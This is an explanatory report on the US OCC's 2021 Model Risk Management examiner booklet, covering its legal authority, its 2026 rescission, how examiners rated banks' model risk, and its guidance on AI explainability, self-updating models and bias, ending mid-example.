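# The OCC's 2021 Model Risk Management booklet and its treatment of AI

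## What the booklet was, what authority it had and why it was withdrawn

*Model Risk Management* (2021) was a booklet of just over a hundred pages from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. The OCC wrote it to show its examiners how to judge a bank's control over its models, the quantitative methods that banks use to estimate such things as the chance that a borrower will default. The OCC issued the booklet on 18 August 2021 and rescinded it on 17 April 2026.

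OCC examiners inspect banks and judge whether their policies, processes, staff and control systems are good enough for the risks the banks run. An examiner who finds a weakness can record it as a matter requiring attention, a written finding that the OCC expects the bank to correct. Examiners work from the Comptroller's Handbook, a set of booklets that each cover one subject, such as fair lending or interest rate risk. The handbook is meant to ensure that examiners look for the same things at different banks.

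Most of the ideas in the booklet came from the "Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management", which the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued jointly in April 2011. The OCC sent it to banks as Bulletin 2011-12 and the Federal Reserve as letter SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

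### What counts as a model, and how models go wrong

Under the 2011 guidance, a model is a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Its input component supplies data and assumptions, its processing component turns them into estimates, and its reporting component puts the estimates into a form that people in the business can use. At a bank that makes car loans, for example, the inputs might be applicants' incomes, debts and repayment records, along with the assumption that future borrowers will behave like past ones. A formula fitted to earlier loans turns these into a probability of default, which is reported to the loan officer as a score.

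A spreadsheet that adds up a column is not a model, because its output is certain. The OCC let each bank classify its own tools and accepted that a bank might manage non-models much less strictly. But in a note to the 2011 definition, the agencies had asked for a "rigorous control process" for more qualitative methods too, and in the booklet the OCC wanted sound risk management for both models and non-models. This gave examiners grounds to ask about almost any tool that influenced a decision.

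Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. An error could harm the car lender if, for example, a programmer enters monthly income where the formula expects annual income, and the bank turns away people who would have repaid. The bank could also misuse a correct formula. It might apply the car-loan score to small businesses, whose finances are very different from a car buyer's, or keep using the score after a recession has changed how people repay. The agencies warned in 2011 that banks can misuse a model in this second way unintentionally, as markets and customers change.

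The risk grows with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, how widely the bank uses it, and how much is at stake. It also grows when models depend on one another. The OCC gave the example of value-at-risk models, which banks use to work out how much capital to hold against their trading positions. A key input is the current value of those positions, which often comes from a separate pricing model, so a mistake in the pricing model carries through to the capital calculation.

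### Who checks the models

Validation is the set of checks meant to verify that a model is sound and performs as intended. It is based on a broader principle that the agencies called effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people with the standing to get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a model's launch has little incentive to find fault with it. One who cannot follow the mathematics will miss the faults, and one whom senior managers ignore cannot get them fixed.

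In the booklet, the OCC applied these ideas to the "three lines of defense", a scheme many banks already used. Business units are the first line. They usually own the models and are accountable for the models' performance. Independent risk management, the second line, validates the models and, under the 2011 guidance, should have the authority to restrict their use. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the validators did their work properly and had the right incentives to report what they found, but does not repeat the validation.

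The OCC recognized that people who build models and people who validate them tend to have very similar skills, so they discuss their work, and informal advice can make the review less independent. At a small bank, one manager may oversee both groups. In that case, the OCC suggested sending disagreements to a management committee for a vote, with the manager typically recused.

### How the OCC built the booklet

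The OCC printed passages of the 2011 guidance in boxes and set its own commentary around them. The commentary often restated a box as a list and sometimes added to it. For example, the box on internal audit covers policies, records, the model inventory (the bank-wide record of models) and the reliability of data. The OCC's list repeated these items and added the assessment of bias in data that could lead to unlawful discrimination in lending. The commentary also contained passages on artificial intelligence (AI), which the agencies had not discussed in 2011. Examination procedures began on page 53, and an internal control questionnaire began on page 84. The questionnaire was a yes/no checklist in which a "no" might indicate higher risk.

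The OCC wrote the booklet for examiners but also announced it to banks. It addressed the covering bulletin, *Model Risk Management: New Comptroller's Handbook Booklet* (2021), to the chief executives of all national banks as well as to its own staff, and noted there that the booklet applied to the supervision of community banks. Banks could therefore read in advance the questions an examiner would ask. In 2026, the agencies counted the booklet among the documents that had informed both examiners' and the industry's understanding of model risk management.

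### What authority it had

The booklet did not itself bind banks. Where a regulation imposed a duty concerning models, the OCC cited the regulation and wrote "must". For instance, the capital rules require certain banks to review and validate the models behind their capital calculations. In much of the rest of the booklet, the OCC wrote "should" and "typically".

US agencies make binding law through regulations, generally after publishing a proposal and responding to public comments. In guidance, an agency only explains how it intends to use its discretion. The OCC bound itself to this distinction in *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), a regulation that took effect on 15 March 2021, five months before the booklet appeared. Under the regulation, examiners may not issue a matter requiring attention for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the OCC may not take enforcement action on that ground.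 Examiners may still cite guidance, in writing, as an example of sound conduct. The Federal Reserve published a parallel rule, also called *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), that April.

The rule grew out of a November 2018 petition in which two trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, asked the agencies to make a recent joint statement on guidance binding on future staff. The agencies granted much of what the groups wanted, according to *Agencies Issue Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), published in the American Bankers Association's own magazine. Under the rule, an examiner could not fault a bank merely for departing from guidance. But the OCC refused the petitioners' request to limit matters requiring attention to violations of law and demonstrably unsafe practices, because its examiners try to catch deficient practices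 before they become violations. It also refused a commenter's request for a safe harbor that would protect banks from criticism if they followed the examples in guidance. The OCC said that the examples are general and that an examiner has to look at the particular bank.

In practice, the difference between enforcing guidance and citing it is small. An examiner could not write that a bank had violated the model guidance by leaving a credit model unvalidated, but could write that the unvalidated model might cause losses, cite the guidance as an example of sound practice, and ask for a correction. One opponent of the rule told the OCC that this distinction might be hard for "human beings to parse in practice" and feared that examiners would become timid. The OCC disagreed and thought both banks and examiners could understand it. Still, a banker who receives such a finding may well think the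 guidance requires the correction, because the two appear together.

Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress before they take effect. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (22 October 2019), GAO concluded that the letter was a rule, which the Federal Reserve had never sent to Congress. GAO reasoned that it was an agency statement with future effect that set out policy. The Act's exception for internal agency procedure did not apply, GAO found, because the letter could change how banks run their core business, from underwriting loans to setting capital.

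GAO accepted that SR 11-7 was non-binding but held that the Act still applied, because Congress had meant it to cover guidance documents too. The opinion concerned only the Federal Reserve's letter, although the OCC had jointly developed the guidance and also issued it. The opinion supports the complaint that the Federal Reserve skipped a step the Act required, but GAO did not examine whether examiners enforced the guidance as if it were law.

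### The dispute over guidance in practice

Banks and their lawyers said that examiners treated guidance as binding. An article from the law firm Hunton accused the regulators of issuing rules "masquerading" as guidance, which had the practical force of regulation without public comment or cost-benefit analysis. In April 2025, the Bank Policy Institute applied this argument to models and called for the repeal of SR 11-7. In a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) objected to supervisors who read guidance in an "overly-prescriptive" way. They relayed some members' reports of examiners who did not appreciate the benefits and risks of particular AI uses, and said this could make banks hesitant. These accounts from the regulated side help show how banks experienced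 supervision, but they cannot show how often examiners overstepped.

The American Bankers Association asked for less in its comments to the White House, which the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported in October 2025. It wanted the agencies to update the model guidance after public notice and comment. It also cited the guidance as proof that banks already worked under extensive rules, writing that they "are subject to model risk management guidance". Formally, the guidance did not bind any bank. The association's wording suggests how far the industry had come to treat it as part of the rulebook, and that this could be convenient as well as burdensome.

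Senior model risk executives at banks opposed the Bank Policy Institute's call to repeal SR 11-7, according to an article on the trade site Risk.net, *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. They wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. They had an interest in keeping detailed guidance, since it gives a risk department more influence within its own bank, but they also did the work it called for and knew how burdensome it was. The OCC had made a similar case in 2021, arguing that guidance makes supervision more predictable and protects banks from unequal treatment. Two public interest groups went further in their comments on the rule, saying that examiners should be free to act early on imprudent practices, above all at large banks, where delay could feed a wider crisis.

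That worry stems from the 2008 financial crisis. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, says banks entered the crisis with complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and with too little independent challenge to expose the flaw. It treats weak model governance as a significant cause of the losses. That is a judgment about a crisis with many causes, but it explains why the agencies cared so much about who may question a model and whether anyone has to listen to the objections.

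### The rescission of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management: Revised Guidance* (2026), rescinded the booklet along with the 2011 guidance, a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, and a 2021 interagency statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. It named no successor to the booklet. The agencies cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling as their reasons. In a news release, the OCC (2026) also referred to reducing "unnecessary burden" and to risk-based examinations.

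The new definition of a model is narrower. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods, drops the mention of mathematical theories but keeps statistical, economic and financial ones, and explicitly excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The OCC had already said in the booklet that deterministic tools might not be models, so the last exclusion is a smaller change than it seems. The word "complex" may matter more, because it gives a bank grounds to stop classifying a simple statistical method as a model. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance and promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

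They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are numerous and complex or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. The OCC had already begun to ease expectations for community banks in October 2025 with *Model Risk Management: Clarification for Community Banks* (2025).

The agencies also stated that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2021 rules already barred examiners from criticizing a bank for non-compliance alone, and the full text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites those rules in a footnote to that sentence. The same footnote still allows supervisory action for violations of law, or for unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

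The larger change was in the detailed requirements. The law firm Orrick compared the two texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and found that general principles had replaced the specific duties of boards and senior managers, the annual review of policies and the list of tasks for internal audit. The new guidance kept effective challenge and the call for independence and standing. But in 2011 the agencies had tied good challenge to separation from model development and to well-designed pay. They now wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how a bank organizes its risk management. Banks can therefore organize the work more freely, but examiners lose some easy checks, since rigor is harder to see than a reporting line.

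The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. Its president, Rob Nichols, said in *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) that the old guidance had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and hurt banks' ability to innovate. Critics in the press mostly criticized the lack of guidance on AI, as in RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026), and said less about the loss of detail on ordinary models. The American Banker article agreed that the 2011 framework fitted large language models badly, and objected only that the agencies had removed it without putting anything in its place. It warned that examiners would still ask how a bank tests and challenges such systems, on grounds of safety and soundness.

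## How an examiner carried out a model risk examination

The examination procedures were optional. OCC examiners carry out a core assessment of each bank using other booklets in the handbook, and they could add the model procedures if a bank's use of models deserved a closer look. An examiner chose which model procedures to use, if any, while planning the examination or after reaching preliminary conclusions in the core assessment. The OCC wrote, "Seldom will every objective or step of the expanded procedures be necessary."

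### Setting the scope

The examiner first reviewed the OCC's supervisory strategy for the bank, work papers from earlier examinations, audit reports and lists of unresolved problems. The examiner then reviewed the bank's policies, its board and committee minutes, and the reports its managers used to oversee models. After that, the examiner asked managers what had changed since the last examination and why. The OCC listed 13 kinds of change to consider, including changes in staff, data, suppliers and the economy. If the head of validation had left, for example, the examiner might choose the steps on staffing and validation and skip most of the others.

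Examiners could also get help from the Risk Analysis Division, part of the OCC's Economics Department. The booklet set no criteria for this help, such as the size of the bank or the type of model. The Economics Department and the OCC office supervising the bank discussed each case and decided what the division would do.

### Rating the quantity of risk

The examiner rated the quantity of risk from the bank's models as low, moderate or high in each of the eight categories that the OCC used in all its supervision: strategic, operational, compliance, credit, liquidity, interest rate, price and reputation risk. The OCC treated model risk as something that could affect all eight, so it was not a separate category. The OCC considered operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, failed systems or human error, the primary one.

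The examiner weighed some factors in nearly every risk category, such as how complex the models were and how uncertain their inputs were, and others that were specific to particular categories. For operational risk, the examiner looked at past losses from modeling weaknesses and at staff turnover. For liquidity risk, the danger that a bank cannot pay what it owes on time, the examiner asked whether the stress scenarios were reasonable. For price risk, the examiner considered how many of the bank's trading instruments had hard-to-model prices.

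The OCC rated the quality of risk management separately from the quantity of risk, but the two ratings overlapped. To rate the quantity, the examiner considered whether the bank had a governance framework for its models (under strategic risk) and how often it monitored them (under operational risk). Lax monitoring could therefore count against a bank in both ratings.

The OCC has since abandoned reputation risk, one of the eight categories. In March 2025 it announced in *Bank Supervision* (2025) that it had told examiners to stop examining for reputation risk and had begun removing the term from its handbook. The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) announced a rule, issued jointly with the FDIC, that bars both agencies from criticizing a bank for reputation risk. The agencies considered the concept subjective and admitted that they had never clearly explained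 how banks should measure it. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026), almost two months after the OCC rescinded the booklet.

Under reputation risk, the booklet directed examiners to biased outcomes, breaches of consumer law and misconduct by suppliers. Most of these problems also fell under compliance or operational risk, so the loss of the reputation risk category has a limited effect on model examinations.

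### Rating the quality of management

The examiner reviewed the bank's policies, processes, personnel and control systems, then rated its management of model risk as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak. The OCC wanted policies to specify in advance such things as how large an error the bank would accept and who could restrict a model's use. The section on processes made up well over half of this part of the procedures and covered the work from planning a model to validating it.

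The examiner sampled a bank's documentation and checked whether someone unfamiliar with a model could learn from it how the model worked and what its limits were. The examiner also looked at overlays, which are judgment-based adjustments that staff make to compensate for a model's known weaknesses. For instance, a bank might raise a model's loss forecast because the model's data came only from good years. The OCC accepted overlays but wanted banks to justify them, show results with and without them, and work on the underlying weakness.

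The examiner assessed personnel by reading board minutes for signs that directors understood and debated the models' risks, and by considering whether staff had the competence and incentives that effective challenge requires. To assess control systems, the examiner reviewed the bank's computer systems, risk managers and internal auditors, and checked whether managers had fixed the problems that the risk managers and auditors found.

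The internal control questionnaire covered much of the same material in 19 pages, with columns for the answer, supporting documents and comments. Examiners decided how much of it to complete. The OCC did not score the answers, and a "no" did not always indicate a problem. For example, "no" was the right answer to the question of whether validators had any responsibility for the model or any stake in its approval.

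### The model inventory

To sample a bank's models, an examiner needs a reliable list of them. Under the procedures, the examiner therefore checked whether the bank kept an up-to-date, bank-wide inventory and had made someone responsible for it. In 2011 the agencies had suggested 11 items of information for each model. In the booklet, the OCC listed 23, which fall into six groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Items from 2011 | Items the OCC added |
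|---|---|---|
| Identify the model | Date of last update | Identifier; version; built in-house or by a third party; technology or approach; status; approval date |
| Define its use | Purpose and products; actual or expected usage; restrictions; outputs and their intended use | None |
| Trace its connections | Inputs and components | Whether one model's output feeds another |
| Assign responsibility | People responsible for development and validation | Owner and users, by title or group |
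| Show its risk and condition | Validation dates; whether it works properly; how long it should remain valid | Type and level of risk |
| Record problems | Exceptions to policy | Issues or limitations; progress in fixing them; overlays |

An examiner could use the risk levels added to the inventory to pick the riskiest models to sample, and the added connections to see which other results would be wrong if one model failed. The OCC also expanded the item on validation dates to include the results, the frequency of monitoring and any material changes to the model.

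In its commentary, the OCC wrote only that an inventory "may include" these items. In the questionnaire, it made them yes/no questions, so each missing item produced a "no". A small bank could still defend a shorter list, because the OCC's procedures called for examiners to judge the level of detail against the complexity of the models and how much the bank used them.

The OCC added that sound risk management typically includes an inventory of all quantitative tools, even those that are not models. A bank that took this literally might have had to list thousands of spreadsheets. Such a list is useful because an examiner who sees only the tools a bank calls models cannot tell whether it has classified the rest correctly. But the OCC did not include a request for the list in the inventory procedure or the questionnaire, so an examiner who relied on those alone would not have asked for it.

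Gaps in a model inventory tend to appear when an examiner compares it with other records. A validation report may cover a model missing from the inventory, or an entry may name as an input another model that has no entry. An entry may also describe a model as in development when loan officers already use it every day. Because checking the inventory was part of internal audit's work, a serious gap could reflect badly on the auditors as well as on the model's owner. In a merger, the examiner checked whether the bank had reviewed the other bank's inventory and whether both banks defined "model" the same way.

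### The three elements of validation

The examiner also sampled validation reports. The procedures called for the examiner to verify that the bank's validation process had the three core elements from the 2011 guidance: an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

Conceptual soundness concerns whether a model's design suits its purpose. For the car-loan score described earlier, the examiner would look for evidence that validators had questioned the choice of variables, compared the formula with alternatives, and checked that the loans used to build the score resembled the bank's current ones. One common test is sensitivity analysis, in which validators change an input slightly and watch the result. If an extra $50 of monthly income cut an applicant's estimated chance of default from 9% to 2%, the formula would probably be unstable. Validators may also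 change several inputs at once, since some faults appear only when inputs change together. If a model's logic was hard to follow, the examiner also considered whether its explainability was adequate for its use.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank first puts a model to use. It includes process verification, which checks that the data going in are still accurate and that the model's parts work as designed. The examiner also checked that only approved people could change the code. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which compares the model with other models or data. If they disagree, the bank should investigate, but the error may be in the benchmark. Monitoring also covers overrides, when staff reject or change a model's result. If loan officers often overrule the score and turn out to be right, the score probably needs revision.

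Outcomes analysis compares a model's results with what happened. Suppose the car-loan model predicts default rates of 1%, 3% and 5% for three groups of borrowers, and the actual rates are 2%, 6% and 10%. The model ranked the groups correctly, so it may still help the bank choose between applicants. But it predicted only half of the defaults, so a bank that relied on it to plan for losses would set aside too little money. This is why the agencies wanted banks to use several tests.

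The main form of outcomes analysis is back-testing, which the 2011 guidance defines as comparing forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The OCC's procedures followed this definition, but its glossary also included tests on the development period. The stricter definition is safer because a model can fit the data used to build it well and still predict badly. When outcomes fell outside the expected range, the examiner checked whether the bank had looked for the cause. The 2011 guidance listed omitted factors, other errors in the model's design and chance as possible causes. The OCC added faulty data and changes in the economy or the bank's business.

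Banks cannot back-test some models. For example, a bank that screens transactions for money laundering cannot compare its alerts with the true amount of laundering, because nobody knows that amount. The OCC described a common alternative in which the bank reviews the alerts to see how many proved useful, then samples transactions the model did not flag to estimate how many suspicious ones it missed.

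### How often a bank had to review its models

In the 2011 guidance, the agencies expected banks to review each model "at least annually" to see whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. They also considered it "generally good practice" to put every model through full validation "at some fixed interval", but did not specify how long that interval should be. The annual review could be much lighter than full validation, since it might simply affirm earlier work.

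The OCC reprinted this paragraph in a box on page 37 of the booklet but softened the annual review everywhere else. Below the box, it wrote that banks generally base the frequency of reviews and validations on risk. The procedure on page 69 had examiners check whether each model received a "periodic" review, and added a check of the documentation. The questionnaire on page 97 asked only whether the bank reviewed each model, not how often.

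The booklet was inconsistent about how often models should be fully validated. The procedure on page 69 told examiners to consider whether models were fully validated "at fixed intervals" and left out the earlier phrase "generally good practice". The questionnaire on page 97 instead asked about a frequency based on risk. An examiner working from the procedure might therefore have pressed a bank harder than one working from the questionnaire. The booklet was also inconsistent about models that had changed. According to the commentary, material changes "may warrant" validation, but according to the list of inventory items, a model with any material change "should be validated".

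None of these passages called for a full validation every year, but people came to read the guidance that way. In its October 2025 bulletin on community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets), the OCC acknowledged that even small, simple banks had carried out full annual validations. Some had set up in-house modeling teams in case a supplier's model became unavailable. The OCC did not say whether banks or examiners had started the misreading, but it promised to repeat the message to its community bank examiners, which suggests that they had some part in it.

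The OCC stated in the bulletin that the guidance did not require community banks to validate models annually. It also promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely because of the frequency or scope of validation that the bank had "reasonably determined" to perform. The word "reasonably" still let an examiner question a bank's choice. The OCC quoted the sentence about a fixed interval but did not mention the one about an annual review, so it was unclear whether community banks still had to carry out that review, which was a lighter check than validation. The uncertainty lasted six months, until the 2026 guidance, which omitted the annual review, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

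### From ratings to findings

At the end of the examination, the examiner filled in a summary table. For each of the eight risk categories, it listed the quantity of risk, the quality of management, the aggregate level of risk (low, moderate or high) and the direction of risk (increasing, stable or decreasing). The booklet contained no formula for combining quantity and quality into the aggregate level.

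The examiner discussed preliminary conclusions with the examiner in charge of the bank. If serious concerns remained unresolved and might materially harm the bank, the examiner widened the examination. Otherwise, the examiner discussed the findings with the bank's managers and, where necessary, obtained commitments to correct problems. The examiner then wrote up the conclusions, including any matters requiring attention, and recommended the timing and staffing of future model examinations.

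The OCC has since made it harder to issue a matter requiring attention. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) announced a joint rule with the FDIC that took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). An examiner may now issue a matter requiring attention for an actual violation of banking law or for a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The practice must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be reasonably expected to do so or to put the federal deposit insurance fund at material risk. Examiners can raise lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank can choose whether to act on. This is much closer to what the trade groups requested in 2018 and the OCC refused in 2021. The OCC also published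 its internal manual on these findings for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

The OCC and FDIC's rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), puts material financial risks ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation", which much of the booklet covered. Some opponents of the rule had argued that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that these critics had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match supervisory experience. Models are a difficult case for the agencies' view because nobody may know whether a model is wrong until someone validates it. Until then, an examiner will struggle to show that it could do material harm.

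### An invented example

A hypothetical bank has 120 models and rates 14 of them as high-risk. Nine models are past due for validation, and three others are in use without ever having been validated. The examiner could find these figures in the bank's own reports, because the OCC suggested that such reports count high-risk models, past-due validations and unvalidated models in use.

For the three unvalidated models, the examiner would turn to the step on validation before use, which includes checking whether the bank has limited the risk in some other way. Because nine validations were late, the examiner would ask whether the bank has enough validators. The examiner would also check whether risk managers had used their authority to restrict any of the 12 models, and whether internal audit had noticed the delays.

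Suppose two of the late validations are for high-risk models and are four months overdue. One of the unvalidated models sets interest rates on car loans. The bank uses it under a temporary exception that caps the amount of lending, and has renewed the exception twice. The board sees the figures every quarter.

One examiner might rate the bank's management as satisfactory because validation is on schedule for 12 of the 14 high-risk models, the board knows about the delays, and the cap limits any loss from the car-loan model. Another might rate it as insufficient because the bank has let validations of high-risk models fall behind schedule and keeps renewing an exception, although the OCC wrote that a bank should validate a model before using it and that exceptions are generally temporary. Both examiners could support their ratings from the booklet, which set no threshold for how many late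 validations were too many.

A fixed limit would also have had problems, because nine late validations of minor models may matter less than one late validation of a model used to set the bank's capital. Without a limit, though, a bank could not know in advance how an examiner would rate it, and two similar banks could receive different ratings. The examiner in charge could keep a single bank's ratings more consistent by comparing the new rating with earlier ones. Earlier figures would also help the examiner judge the direction of risk. If 20 validations had been late a year before, nine would be an improvement.

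The 2026 guidance still generally calls for validating a model before its first use, with exceptions for urgent business needs, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. But under the rule that took effect in November 2026, the stricter examiner could no longer issue a matter requiring attention just because the car-loan model was unvalidated. The examiner would have to show that using the model could reasonably be expected to materially harm the bank's finances, and the cap on lending would make that difficult.

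## How examiners were to judge AI and machine-learning models

### When AI counted as a model

In the booklet, the OCC defined AI as the use of computational tools for tasks that traditionally required human analysis. It treated machine learning as a subcategory in which a system improves automatically through experience, with little or no human intervention. The definition of AI was broad, and the OCC's examples included credit underwriting, trading algorithms and chatbots, but also robotic process automation, which often means software that follows fixed rules to copy data from one system to another. The booklet appeared 15 months before ChatGPT and did not mention generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content.

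The OCC wrote that "some AI may meet the definition of a model" and noted that AI outputs are not always quantitative. It expected controls to match the risk of the function that an AI system supported, whether or not the bank classified the system as a model.

This rule is easy to apply to a credit-scoring system that estimates each applicant's chance of default. The system is a model because its output is a number, and a bank can lose a lot of money by lending badly, so both its classification as a model and its use support strict controls.

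A customer chatbot is harder to classify. It may calculate probabilities to choose its words, but the customer receives sentences, so a bank could reasonably decide that it is not a model. Under the OCC's rule, the controls would depend on how the bank used the chatbot. Light checks would be enough for one that only gives branch opening hours. If the same software explains how to dispute a card charge, a wrong answer could cost customers money and put the bank in breach of consumer law, so the bank would need much stronger controls.

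Whether a tool was classified as a model still mattered in the examination, because the OCC wrote nearly all the procedures for models. An examiner who agreed that the chatbot was not a model had few steps for applying the OCC's sensible principle to it.

### The seven practices and the missing procedures

The OCC listed seven practices that sound management of AI risk typically includes:

- due diligence and risk assessments as the bank introduces AI
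- enough qualified staff to run the AI and control its risks
- an inventory of AI uses
- a risk level for each use
- clear limits on how the bank uses AI
- checks that the results are sound, fair and unbiased
- technology controls, such as restricted access, activity logs and protection against malware

The OCC added that the risk may be higher where AI helps a bank comply with the law, protect customer information or carry out critical operations.

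None of the seven practices had its own examination objective. In the 31 pages of procedures, the OCC mentioned AI only three times. On page 59, it told examiners to consider whether a bank's policies set standards for documenting how AI models work and covered the validation of AI models that change as new data arrive. On page 63, it told them to assess whether the bank considered explainability when rating the risk of AI models. The questionnaire repeated these three points and did not mention AI elsewhere.

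The gap was smaller for AI systems that were models, because most of the seven practices had close equivalents in the general procedures. Examiners already checked whether a bank assessed the risk of a new model, employed competent staff, limited the model's use and controlled access to it. The model inventory recorded the type of technology, so an examiner could identify the machine-learning models.

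The chatbot would not appear in that inventory, so the examiner would have to ask for the separate inventory of AI uses, which the OCC recommended in its commentary but left out of the procedures. The examiner would also have to decide how complete that inventory should be and what evidence would show that a system producing text rather than numbers gave "fair" results.

### Explainability

The OCC defined explainability as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand an AI system's decision processes and outcomes. Many banks rate each model's risk and use the rating to decide how often and how thoroughly to validate it. Examiners were to assess whether the ratings of AI models took explainability into account.

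Suppose one lending model adds up points for ten facts about an applicant, while another combines hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow by reading the formula. Even if both make the same decisions, the second might deserve a higher risk rating because its errors are harder to spot. The OCC did not specify how much weight a bank should give to that difficulty.

The OCC did not prohibit opaque models. It accepted that the theory and logic of some AI models may not be transparent, which makes their conceptual soundness hard to evaluate. How explainable a model had to be depended on its use and the risk of that use. For significant decisions such as credit underwriting, the OCC wanted a "thorough understanding" of how the model reached its conclusions. A bank might therefore use an opaque model to select recipients for a marketing brochure, but not to approve loans.

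The demand was weaker in the parts of the booklet that examiners worked from directly. The procedure on explainability on page 70 did not mention AI or underwriting. The questionnaire on page 97 asked only whether management "considered" transparency and explainability for complex models, so a bank could answer yes after discussing the subject at one meeting.

The OCC told examiners to discuss with managers how the bank had explored different approaches to explaining its models, what limitations it had found and what compensating controls it used. For example, a bank that only partly understood an underwriting model might cap the size of the loans the model could approve, or have a loan officer review the applications it rejected. The OCC did not recommend a particular explanation technique or set a minimum standard for explainability.

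### An invented underwriting example

A bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on car loans. Its validators change two inputs for one applicant, first separately and then together.

| Test | Years in current job | Share of credit card limit used | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original applicant | 5 | 30% | 4.0% |
| Shorter time in job | 1 | 30% | 4.2% |
| Higher card use | 5 | 60% | 4.3% |
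| Both changes | 1 | 60% | 15.0% |

If the two effects added up, the last figure would be 4.5%. A validator who changed only one input at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much. Under the OCC's procedures, examiners were to consider whether validators varied several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions.

The examiner would next ask whether the jump reflected how people actually repay. Suppose that only 60 of the 40,000 past borrowers in the bank's data had been in their jobs only a short time and had high card use, and that nine of them defaulted. That is 15%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 26%. The interaction is probably real, but the bank does not know how strong it is. The examiner could ask for results from later loans that the developers had not used to build the model.

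A plausible reason for the interaction is that a new employee who loses the job may have few savings and little credit left. The examiner would want to know whether the bank's staff could give such a reason, and what they had done about the uncertainty. Under the 2011 guidance, their options included changing the model, relying on it less, limiting its use and developing a new approach.

The examiner would also ask how the validators chose which inputs to combine. A model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Nobody can review all of these by hand, so a bank needs a way to find the combinations that matter.

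Software that explains a model's predictions can help but can also mislead. One widely used method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. In this example, the estimated probability of default rises by 11 percentage points. With the original applicant as the baseline, SHAP assigns 5.45 of those points to the shorter time in the job and 5.55 to the higher card use.

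Those figures add up correctly, but fixing one problem would remove nearly all of the added risk, not about half as they suggest. If the applicant's card use fell back to 30%, the estimate would drop from 15% to 4.2%. A loan officer who saw only the two contributions would not have the thorough understanding that the OCC wanted. The applicant might also get poor advice, and US law entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons for the decision.

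### Models that change as data arrive

Some AI models regularly adjust their parameters, the numbers that determine how much each input counts. The version validators approved in January may therefore differ from the one making decisions in June. The OCC suggested that a bank's policies cover the priority, scope and frequency of validation for such models, including their algorithms and parameters.

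The booklet did not explain how to tell an ordinary update from a material change that called for a new validation. A model that updated itself nightly would need validating every day if every update counted as material, but it could change a great deal without anyone checking it if none did.

A bank might set its own threshold and treat an update as material if it changes the approval rate by more than one percentage point. But ten weekly updates that each raise the rate by half a point would raise it by five points in total, without any single update crossing the threshold. An examiner could catch this by asking whether the bank compared each new version with the last validated one or only with the previous week's.

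A model that updates itself can change without anyone editing its code. In addition to the usual controls on who may change the code, which suit models that programmers revise by hand, the bank needs to control the new data the model learns from and keep earlier versions in case it has to go back to one.

### Bias from combinations of inputs

The OCC warned that interactions among a model's inputs could produce unintended outcomes even when no single input was biased. It gave AI models as an example and added that a model's complexity could hide the source of the bias from managers who did not understand the model.

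Suppose a bank has 400 applicants, half of them from a minority group. They live in the east or west of a city and work in factories or shops, with 100 applicants in each of the four combinations. Minority applicants make up 80% of the factory workers in the east and 80% of the shop workers in the west, but only 20% of each of the other two combinations. They make up half of the applicants in each district and in each type of work, so neither fact alone helps predict a person's group, but the two together predict it correctly 80% of the time. A model that rejected all the factory workers in the east and all the shop workers in the west would reject 160 of the 200 minority applicants and only 40 of the other 200.

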